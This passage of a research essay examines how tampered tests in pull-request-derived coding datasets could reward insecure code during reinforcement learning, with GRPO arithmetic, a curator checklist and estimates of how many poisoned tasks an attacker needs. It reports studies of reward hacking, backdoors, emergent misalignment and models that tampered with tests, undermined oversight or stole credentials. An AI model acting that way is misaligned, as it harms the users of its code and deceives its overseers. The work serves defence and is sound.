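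SWE-Universe combines the two arrangements. Its agent writes a script that either runs the project's existing tests or, where they are hard to run separately, runs a new test written by the agent. Chen and colleagues also use a detector to reject scripts that only search the source files for certain text. The detector checks for shortcuts by the agent and does not evaluate the intentions of whoever wrote the patch.

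### Ways in without the usual review

An issue from an unconnected user is some evidence that the problem was real and that someone outside the project's team wanted it solved. But requiring one reduces the number of pull requests with tests in SWE-rebench V2 from 8.6 million to about 806,000. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore released another collection of more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests without a linked issue. They took these from repositories that had already produced working tasks and reused those repositories' installation instructions.

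A model writes the problem statements for these tasks from the pull request's description and patch. Badertdinov and colleagues tested this method on 509 pull requests that already had reference statements, and a model judge flagged 23% of the new statements as revealing some detail of the implementation. They describe the collection as larger but less reliable, though they are concerned about leaked answers, not the contributor's honesty. Chen and colleagues built 90,571 tasks from pull requests without issues, using the titles and descriptions as problem statements. In tasks like these, the contributor supplies the account of the problem as well as the fix and the tests, and there may be no report from another user to compare them with.

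Other methods don't use pull requests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, collected 899,741 repositories to train agents that work through a command line. They found that rules based on stars and commits limited how many repositories they could use, so they trained a model to score each file for completeness and for whether it could run. This filter kept 196,051 repositories, of which about 32,000 produced working containers. Another model then read documentation and scripts from each project and wrote the tasks and the code that checks the answers.

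A repository can qualify under this method without anyone merging a contribution. A person could create a project alone and write everything the model read from it. He would have less precise control than someone who supplied a test, because he would not write the checks himself, but he would not need the patience that the xz attacker showed.

People can also contribute tasks directly to some datasets. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) started *Multi-SWE-RL*, a community project, with 4,723 tasks from 76 widely used repositories. The organisers invite outsiders to add more tasks and plan updates that credit them as authors. Sharing the work is sensible, since the organisers needed about a year to produce 1,632 high-quality tasks for their benchmark. But it gives curators another group of people to consider, because a volunteer who prepares a task's container or test commands can affect the reward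 without having contributed to the original project.

Builders also depend on whoever hosts the files. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on long tasks, uses the public dataset SWE-Gym but omits 31 of its 2,438 tasks because their container images (the stored files from which containers start) were no longer available. A missing image only removes a task, but a replaced image could change how the tests run, and the builder would notice only by comparing it with a known copy. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that outside software packages may also change or disappear, which matters when someone rebuilds a container from its instructions.

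### How tasks spread from one dataset to another

SWE-Gym is small by current standards, with tasks from 11 repositories, but many later projects use it. *SWE-Master* (2026) combines it with three other public sets: R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the first version of SWE-rebench. *SWE-World* (2026) converts tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench into a common format and adds 16,600 new ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and the tasks released with MiMo-V2.6, among others. *When Every Rollout Fails* also includes R2E-Gym in its training pool.

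The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in a much larger training run. The company Reflection trained its Beam model for four weeks on more than 100 million attempts at tasks of all kinds. For software engineering, it began with tasks from its own pipeline, commercial suppliers and seven public collections: Scale-SWE, SWE-rebench V2, Multi-SWE-RL, SWE-smith, MEnvData, R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym. It then selected a subset by language, quality and difficulty, so a task in the initial pool did not necessarily reach the model.

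A contributor to one of SWE-Gym's 11 projects may therefore have had work in the candidate pools of at least five later efforts, even though the developers of those efforts never chose that project themselves. None of these contributions is known to have included a tampered test, but if one had, the test would have been copied along with the rest of the work.

Reflection's checks are more thorough than most. Language models compare each task's description with its tests, and AI agents run alternative solutions to find requirements that are unfair or too weak. These checks may well catch some tampered tests by their content, but the report describes no check on who wrote or approved the original changes. Reflection also limited repeated versions of the same change, and *SWE-World* removed duplicates. These steps prevent one task from counting many times but still leave one copy in place.

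Reusing a dataset can also leave little time to examine it. *Avalon-M1* added many of its public datasets during training as other developers released them, and had problems with nearly all of them, including reward hacking and incomplete instructions. Its developers plan to release improved versions. If they do, other builders will probably use these too, which will put tasks from the original repositories another step away from the people who wrote them.

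The copies may carry less information about their origins than the first dataset did. Zhao and colleagues delete references to later versions and other Git records from their containers so that a model cannot look up the published fix. The KAT-Coder developers remove the Git history and commit metadata for the same reason. This is good practice, but it removes names and dates that a curator might need, so the builder has to store them somewhere the model cannot reach. Converting several datasets to a common format can also lose these details if the new format has no place for them.

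Corrections to a repository do not spread to datasets as easily as tasks do. A container preserves the code at one moment. Badertdinov and colleagues count this as an advantage because later changes to the repository cannot break the task. But if the project's maintainers discovered a tampered test and removed it, the container and every dataset that had copied it would still hold the old version.

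### Questions to ask about a dataset

A curator can ask a dataset's builders the following questions or answer them from a sample of its tasks. The repositories that supply the most tasks are a good place to start.

1. Which repositories do the tasks come from, and how many does each one supply?
2. What did a repository need to qualify, and did the builders relax the rules for some languages?
3. Did a maintainer merge every change, and was that maintainer someone other than its author?
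4. Who wrote the tests that decide the reward? If a model wrote them, did they have to accept the contributor's patch?
5. Who described the problem? If it was a user, does that account have any visible connection to the author of the fix? If it was a model, what did it read?
6. Which parts of the task come from someone other than the pull request's author, including the older tests?
7. Can outsiders submit tasks to the dataset directly, and who reviews what they send?
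8. Which tasks came from earlier datasets, in which versions, and can the curator trace each one to its original pull request?
9. Do the records still identify the author, the approver and the exact commit, or did somebody remove these details while cleaning the data?
10. Who hosts the container images, who can replace them, and how would the builder notice a replacement?
11. If a project later withdrew a change because it no longer trusted the contributor, who would tell the people using the dataset?

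## Working out what a tampered test would teach

A test influences training only through which attempts it passes and fails. Once a curator knows who could have written a test, they can therefore assess what harm it could do by imagining a secure and an insecure solution to the same task and working out the reward for each.

### How a test can favour insecure code

In another invented example, a small web framework issues a login token when a user signs in. The token is a string of characters that proves the user's identity for the next hour. The time limit matters because anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires. A contributor fixes a bug in the login code and adds tests in the same pull request.

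His tests may not test the security check. They confirm that a fresh token works and a garbled one fails, but never try an expired one, so code passes whether or not it checks the time.

A test may instead openly require insecure behaviour. For example, it might present a token that expired yesterday and pass only if the framework lets the user in. A careful reviewer would ask for a reason, and there might be one, such as a grace period for computers whose clocks disagree.

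A test can also fail the secure solution without mentioning the insecure behaviour, by checking for an ordinary result under conditions in which secure code cannot produce it. In the benchmark that Roesner and Kohno gave to self-revising agents, for example, every test server presented a certificate that secure code rejects. A real project might run such a server for legitimate reasons, and Roesner and Kohno accept that switching off certificate checks can make sense on an internal network. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to know how the test runs as well as what it contains.

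A test that openly requires the insecure behaviour and a test that fails the secure solution both give insecure code a reward of one and secure code a reward of zero. If a test only omits the security check, secure and insecure code both get a reward of one.

### What the reward does with eight attempts

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give its central formula:

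A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the login fix, the number that *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments. Two attempts ignore the expiry time and six check it. The test requires the framework to accept an expired token, so the insecure attempts get a reward of 1 and the secure attempts get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each insecure attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each secure attempt has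 an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the two insecure solutions and away from the six secure ones.

More generally, if a share p of the attempts passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). For this test, that gives:

| Insecure attempts (pass) | Secure attempts (fail) | Advantage of each insecure attempt | Advantage of each secure attempt |
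|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

An insecure attempt is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one among the eight. But if all eight attempts are secure and fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards produce no gradient (the signal used to update the weights), and that one variant of GRPO discards them. Another variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs as before.

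A tampered test can reinforce only what the model tries, and the model cannot read the hidden test to find out what would pass. If the model ignores expiry in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts will do so is about 8%, and if it ignores expiry in 10%, the chance is 57%. A capable model that almost always checks expiry would seldom earn the reward, so the most blatant kind of tampered test may be among the least effective.

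This protection weakens if the developer rewrites task descriptions to match the tests, as the teams behind GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2 do. The description might then ask for a login system that accepts expired tokens, and most attempts would comply. Once all eight complied, they would again receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing more from the task. Training would push the model most strongly towards the insecure behaviour while only some attempts followed the odd requirement.

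Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers support this account. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A fault that gave the wrong reward only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature earned.

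A developer watching the training run might see nothing wrong, because the reward rises either way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward increases while correctness falls. It shows that developers generally can't detect the wrongly accepted answers from what they can observe in this kind of training. Finding them requires separate information about correctness, such as an audit of some of the answers.

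### When a missing check still favours insecure code

If secure and insecure attempts all pass, every advantage is zero. If some fail for unrelated reasons, such as a typing error, but secure and insecure attempts fail equally often, neither kind gets a higher reward on average.

The balance changes when secure code is harder to get right. Suppose four of the eight attempts check whether a token has expired and four do not, and no test uses an expired token. All four insecure attempts pass. Two of the secure attempts also pass, but the other two fail because a mistake in the time calculation locks out users with fresh tokens. The six passing attempts each have an advantage of +0.58, and the two failing attempts each have −1.73. The insecure attempts therefore average +0.58 and the secure ones −0.58, even though no test requires insecure code.

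Security checks often make code longer. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) notes that most security fixes add something, such as an extra condition. Longer code leaves more room for mistakes, and an agent with a limited number of steps may run out before finishing it. Stricter code can also reject an input that an older test uses. Where the secure version is just as easy to write, such as when the programmer only has to call a safer function, the omission gives insecure code no such advantage.

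Experiments have not yet shown that this effect is large. The same paper trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, with a reward that combined security with resemblance to the model's original code. Without the security part, the model scored about 48% for safe code, barely different from its 47.6% before training, while the full method reached 54%. The rest of the reward measured length and structure instead of running tests, so this is only a rough comparison with test-based training.

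*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is closer in one respect, because it examines naturally weak tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, such tests raised the training reward by about eight points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. The share of answers wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. The tests accepted wrong answers to short programming problems, and the model apparently found no reliable way to exploit them. Tests that accept insecure code might be easier to exploit, because a model can repeat the same shortcut in many programs.

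An attacker would probably gain little by leaving one more check out of a project's tests. Tests in real projects already lack many checks, and audits show that benchmark tests often accept patches known to be wrong. A test that fails secure code changes the reward much more directly.

### Code that works but is not secure

The effect of a tampered test depends on how often a model writes insecure code without any encouragement. Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, measured this on SWE-bench. They collected patches by four models that nobody had tried to mislead, kept those that fixed the issue and passed the project's full test suite, and screened them for vulnerabilities. Between 4.3% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 6.0% (Qwen3-Coder) of these patches were vulnerable.

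The rate is much higher in places where human programmers have already made mistakes. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 186 tasks from feature requests for which the original programmers had submitted vulnerable code. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the SWE-Agent program produced working solutions for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

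Newer models write more working code without closing the gap between working and secure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions listed only the features required and did not mention security. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%. So for each agent, roughly two-thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests.

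The design of that benchmark also shows the effect of omitting tests. Its builders kept a set of functional tests only if both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the program passed it, and they wrote separate security tests that only the repaired version could pass. A model trained on the functional tests alone would get the same reward for either version. Most tasks built from pull requests have no separate security tests.

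These figures differ because the tasks do. Four to six per cent is a better guide to ordinary bug fixes, while the other two benchmarks use tasks where security flaws are most likely. How often a model produces a flaw affects how much a tampered test would teach it. If a model makes a particular mistake half the time, most groups of eight attempts will contain both secure and insecure solutions, so a test that fails the secure ones will have a strong effect. If the model almost never makes the mistake, the test has little to reinforce.

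The text of an issue can change those odds. Peng and colleagues added insecure advice, worded like ordinary suggestions from a developer, to issue descriptions. With GPT-5 mini and an agent called OpenHands, 40.7% of attempts to introduce one type of information leak succeeded, and the resulting patches still passed every test. A builder who reviews a suspicious test should therefore also read the issue.

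### Whether the habit spreads to other tasks

A model that writes code accepting expired tokens in one training task has harmed nobody. The attacker benefits only if the model does something similar when it writes software for other people.

Roesner and Kohno's agents carried their habit into different kinds of work. After exposure to the poisoned benchmark, each agent solved five tasks, three times each, in which a secure connection was only incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Depending on the agent and the wording, 10 to 15 of the 15 solutions disabled the certificate check, while the original agents never disabled it. But the exposed agents could rely on their own written instructions or tools in every task, and a habit learned through reinforcement learning may spread less reliably.

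Experiments that do change a model's weights mostly study cheating on tests, and they find that cheating carries over to some new tasks more than others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where it could cheat, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating solution could pass. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on similar tasks from SWE-bench and on written tasks unlike the training environments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in a small test environment also appeared on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and less often on harder LeetCode problems.

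*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. In reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned models to imitate 371 written examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without any prompting to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. When asked to cheat, both exploited about 35%, so they differed mainly in their tendency to cheat rather than their ability. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train therefore cannot know how far a habit will spread.

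A wider concern comes from a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 Python requests answered with vulnerable code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not appear when the training code was secure or when the request presented the insecure code as educational.

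Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could also make models broadly misaligned. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with another model as the grader, and in separate runs rewarded insecure code or bad advice on health, law or car repair. Broad misalignment emerged in many of these areas, and was greater in models that had not already had safety training. The grader's reward resembles that of a test that fails secure solutions, but it applied to every answer in the run, while a tampered test would affect only a few tasks.

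Cheating on tests had a weaker effect in the same study. By the end of training, a version of o3-mini tampered with unit tests in about 80% of its attempts, but it scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. However, it became more deceptive. It more often stated answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them, and it was more willing to remove safety oversight to improve a measured result.

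Anthropic reported a stronger effect later in 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, through either its instructions or extra training documents, and then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight. A training prompt that described cheating as acceptable prevented most of this other misbehaviour, even though the models still cheated.

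Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheating methods, even though the instructions also prohibited using them. The most misaligned runs in that setting had overall misalignment scores of only 4.0% to 6.4%. When the information came from training documents instead, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. One Olmo run scored 12.8% overall and framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one scenario. The comparison model, trained with the loopholes closed, also became slightly more misaligned, so something other than learning to cheat may have caused part of that run's increase.

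Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect using deliberately wrong tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect expected results and described the possible cheats in its instructions. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment rose as they learned. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The experiment shows that bad tests can change behaviour well beyond the tasks they score, but it used only wrong tests and told the model how to cheat on them.

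At a much larger scale, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, while the version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or gave it no chance to earn reward by misbehaving. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score.

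A tampered test would probably teach a different lesson from the cheating experiments. In most of those, the model could tell that it was getting round a test. In a typical repository task the test is hidden from the model, and there may be no sign that the login code is a cheat. If the description asks for the insecure behaviour, the model is following instructions, which resembles the educational framing that prevented broad misalignment in Betley and colleagues' study. The model would more likely pick up a narrow habit, such as leaving out expiry checks, than change its conduct more widely. This is an inference, since none of these experiments rewarded insecure code through a few tampered tests in an otherwise ordinary collection.

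Further training may not remove such a habit. Roesner and Kohno continued to develop two contaminated agents, one of each type, on clean tasks. Afterwards, 28 of 30 solutions from the first agent and all 30 from the second still disabled the certificate check. The clean tasks accepted code with or without the check, so nothing discouraged the flaw. When tasks penalised the flaw, the first agent's figure fell to 8 of 30. GRPO's formula gives a reason to expect something similar in models, since thousands of ordinary tasks do little against an insecure habit if their tests never check for it. More hopefully, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 good examples. But those examples showed the model what to do, which a test that accepts both versions does not.

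### A general decline or a hidden trigger

The attacker might instead hope for a backdoor, with the model writing secure code unless a chosen trigger appears in the request. The trigger would be closer to the private key in the xz attack, and ordinary security evaluations would be less likely to reveal the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning can create such behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when they were written as mathematics problems. Every request appeared in both plain and mathematical form, and the model lost reward if it answered the plain version of a harmful one. After 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form had risen from 8% to 82%, while the rate for plain requests had barely changed. Guo and colleagues produced another triggered backdoor by adding specially written prompts to the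 training data, without changing the checker. Harmful answers increased by an average of 73% when the trigger was present, and the model behaved much as before when it was absent.

In both cases the attacker wrote the prompts, and Khursheed and colleagues also set the reward for the same request with and without the trigger. The model needs this kind of contrast to learn when to misbehave. A contributor who plants one test controls the reward on that task but not on similar tasks from other projects. To teach a precise trigger, he would probably need several coordinated tasks, including some that penalise the insecure code. The trigger might also have to appear in the issue text and survive any rewriting by the developer.

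Roesner and Kohno likewise found that their benchmarks were far less effective at teaching models to release sensitive data in response to a keyword than at teaching them to disable certificate checks. The models tended to treat the keyword as specific to the program they were working on, whereas they applied the familiar shortcut of disabling a certificate check in other programs too. The researchers also had partial success with two other familiar mistakes, skipping the signature check on a login token and loading data files unsafely. A reviewer with little time could start with tests that involve such common shortcuts.

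Other attacks can also teach a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes experiments in which a few crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, in one case aimed at a particular repository. It also describes a model that learned to insert exploitable bugs under a trigger condition and kept doing so after safety training. Those attacks put the bad code or the triggered behaviour directly into the training data, whereas a test only scores what the model has already written.

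If a planted test had any effect, it would therefore most plausibly be a small general increase in one kind of insecure code. The increase might be largest in programs that resemble the original project or use the same library, but it would lack the secrecy and precision of a deliberate trigger. A before-and-after comparison of the model's code could thus use ordinary requests, but it should cover both similar and unrelated programs.

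## Estimating how many tampered tasks would be enough

As of December 2026, nobody has published an experiment measuring how the number of tampered tests in a coding model's training set affects the resulting flaws. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of faulty checks on agents' work, only audits of the checks. A builder can still roughly estimate how many tampered tasks would be enough from experiments that poisoned training data in other ways, and from research on what a model learns when its checker makes mistakes.

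### Experiments with known amounts of poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents among the ordinary text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, 250 documents were just 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of ordinary ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

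These models learned by imitating text that contained the bad output, which a test does not supply. The trigger phrase also made the attacker's task easier because it never appeared in the ordinary text, so nothing there taught the models to respond to it differently. An attacker who wants a general habit, such as ignoring expiry times, lacks this advantage, because some ordinary tasks may penalise the habit. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. When they continued training on clean text, a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened.

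Guo and colleagues come closer, because their models learned from verifiable rewards. They introduced a backdoor through specially written prompts, adding 200 of them to sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, an average of about 2%. Models from several families learned the backdoor. When the researchers varied the amount of ordinary data but kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed, the backdoor's strength stayed roughly the same.

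The 200 prompts produced about 8,000 scored attempts, because the models made eight attempts at each prompt on each of five passes through the data. The researchers had also chosen the prompts carefully. When they skipped one screening step, the attack's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 64.5% to 32.8%. Because they wrote the prompts, they could also influence what the model tried, which someone who writes a hidden test usually cannot do.

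Guo and colleagues also trained models to imitate harmful answers directly. On familiar kinds of request, about 50 examples worked as well as the 200 prompts used in reinforcement learning. On less familiar harmful tasks, the backdoor learned from 50 examples worked only 27.4% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the one learned through reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning may need more poisoned samples but produce a backdoor that carries over better to unfamiliar tasks.

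*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like real coding work, but also the one that gave the attacker the most power. The attacker controlled the entire fine-tuning of two small coding models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and taught them to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The training data combined about 2,400 clean records of solved tasks with roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned records (25% or 50% of the clean number). On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time with either amount of poisoned data. In five unfamiliar repositories, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials with the smaller amount and 84% to 95% with the larger. A short period of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then restored much of the models' lost coding ability but hardly affected the backdoor.

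These results suggest that the amount needed to make a behaviour appear in new projects can be much greater than the amount needed to make it appear at all. They do not show the minimum, since Syros and colleagues report no rate below 25%. They also do not show whether the number or the share matters, because both doubled together.

### Random errors and errors that agree

Other research seems to point the opposite way, since models often learn well from a checker that makes many mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results, although the margin of error allowed a loss of nearly three points. At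 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

The arithmetic explains this tolerance. Let A be the advantage an attempt would have under correct results, and p the chance that the results for its group are reversed. The advantage is then A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, which averages to:

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. The result depends on the errors being independent and redrawn each time the model is given a problem. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not model a checker's persistent blind spots.

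A tampered test that accepts insecure code and rejects secure code reverses the correct result every time, so for that task p is 1 and the average advantage is −A. Repeating the task in training reinforces the error. The effects of tampered tests in different projects also add up if the tests all reward the same flaw, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

As a simplified calculation, suppose T tasks reward a flaw, K tasks penalise it, and the tests in all other tasks don't check for it. If each of the T and K tasks pushes equally hard, the net push towards the flaw is proportional to T − K, whatever the size of the whole set. In a set of 32,000 tasks where only 30 have a test that rejects expired tokens, 40 tampered tasks would outweigh those 30, although they make up about 0.1% of the set. If 300 tasks had such a test, the same 40 would only slow the model in learning to reject expired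 tokens. Real tasks push with unequal force, and a small net push may have no visible effect, so the calculation gives only the direction of the change. It does offer a reason why the number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found.

Experiments confirm that the pattern of errors matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct one. These models stayed less accurate than models trained with a correct checker. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the correct answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, apparently because every error pushed them in the same direction. A builder who compared the two faulty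 checkers by their overall error rates at the start of training would have expected the opposite result.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing a faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps, from one in ten to one in two. This restored much of the lost accuracy in the milder cases, and in the worst case it prevented collapse when they did it on every second step. But in most cases the models kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, and learned to combine it with correct answers. Code that works but is insecure is a similar combination, which is another reason to doubt that ordinary tasks would remove the habit. However, the faulty checker in that experiment scored every problem on at least half of the steps, while a few hundred tampered tasks in a large set would affect a much smaller share of training.

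Some of the same results favour the defender. When a rewarded feature was rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers, it usually faded, because correct answers without it earned rewards more often. A flaw that usually breaks a program would probably fade for the same reason, but one that ordinary tests never detect would not.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate, and that the worst outcomes come from false acceptances that a model can learn to cause. Even random errors harm some models more than others. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

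### Why naturally weak tests did little harm

Tests in real datasets already contain persistent errors that run in one direction, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports the best experiment on whether these errors harm a model. The researchers registered their plan and criteria in advance, which limits the temptation to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They trained two sets of models on the same 250 short Python problems, with five runs of 400 steps per set. They rewarded one set using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a stricter collection of about 105 per problem.

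Despite the inflated training reward described earlier, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The researchers also examined all 2,821 attempts that the original tests had wrongly accepted in the main experiment and confirmed bugs in about 48%, so the small gap isn't explained by the extra rewards going to sound code.

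Wrong programs earned rewards from the first training steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training did not teach them to exploit the tests. The weak tests also had different flaws, so a wrong program that passed on one problem was little help on the next.

Tampered tests would differ on that last point, because an attacker would choose the same flaw each time. An average score on new problems could also miss the damage. A model that ignored expiry times slightly more often would still write code that passes most tests, so the 0.20-point result doesn't show whether such a change occurred. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and solved problems far simpler than repository tasks.

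So the experiment is good evidence that a training set can contain many ordinary weak tests without much harm, but poor evidence about tests that share a purpose. It also shows how a builder could estimate, before training and with little compute, where wrong code will earn rewards. The researchers took 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted where wrong code would later earn rewards, with a correlation of 0.80. To use the method on security flaws, a builder would need a second set of tests that check for them.

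### A rough estimate

Suppose that 200 tampered tasks would be enough. This number comes from Guo and colleagues and is only a placeholder, for the reasons above. We can estimate the work it would take an attacker from SWE-rebench V2, which obtained 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, or about nine each. Those tasks came from about 5.5% of the 583,809 pull requests that met its written conditions. At these rates, 200 tasks is the whole output of about 22 average repositories (200 / 9), or of about 3,600 ordinary candidate pull requests (200 / 0.055). The table repeats this calculation for the other experiments.

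| Tampered tasks assumed | Where the number comes from | Share of the set | Average repositories | Ordinary candidate pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Guo and colleagues, imitation | 0.16% | 6 | 900 |
| 200 | Guo and colleagues, verifiable rewards | 0.6% | 22 | 3,600 |
| 250 | Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 0.8% | 28 | 4,500 |
| 600 | Syros and colleagues, lower level | 1.9% | 67 | 10,900 |
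| 1,200 | Syros and colleagues, higher level | 3.7% | 133 | 21,800 |

The repository column assumes the best case for the attacker, in which he wrote every task the pipeline took from those projects. If he wrote one in ten, he would need about 220 repositories to supply 200 tasks. The last column counts merged pull requests that resolve an issue and change tests. If he got one merged every working day, he would need more than 14 years to reach 3,600.

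Several things could make the attacker's work much easier. Most of the discarded pull requests are lost because the pipeline can install only about one repository in five. If candidates were spread evenly, about 27% of a contributor's pull requests to projects that do install would become tasks, so he would need about 730 to produce 200 tasks. Some projects also supply far more tasks than others. If a builder also uses the 120,000 or more tasks that lack a linked issue, the average rises to about 42 tasks per repository, and five repositories would supply 200. If a developer makes several variants of each task, each tampered pull request would produce several tampered tasks.

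Far fewer than 200 tampered tasks could also be enough if the model already makes the chosen mistake often and few other tasks penalise it. Guo and colleagues spent part of their effort overcoming safety training that had taught their models to refuse. A model usually has no comparable training against forgetting an expiry check.

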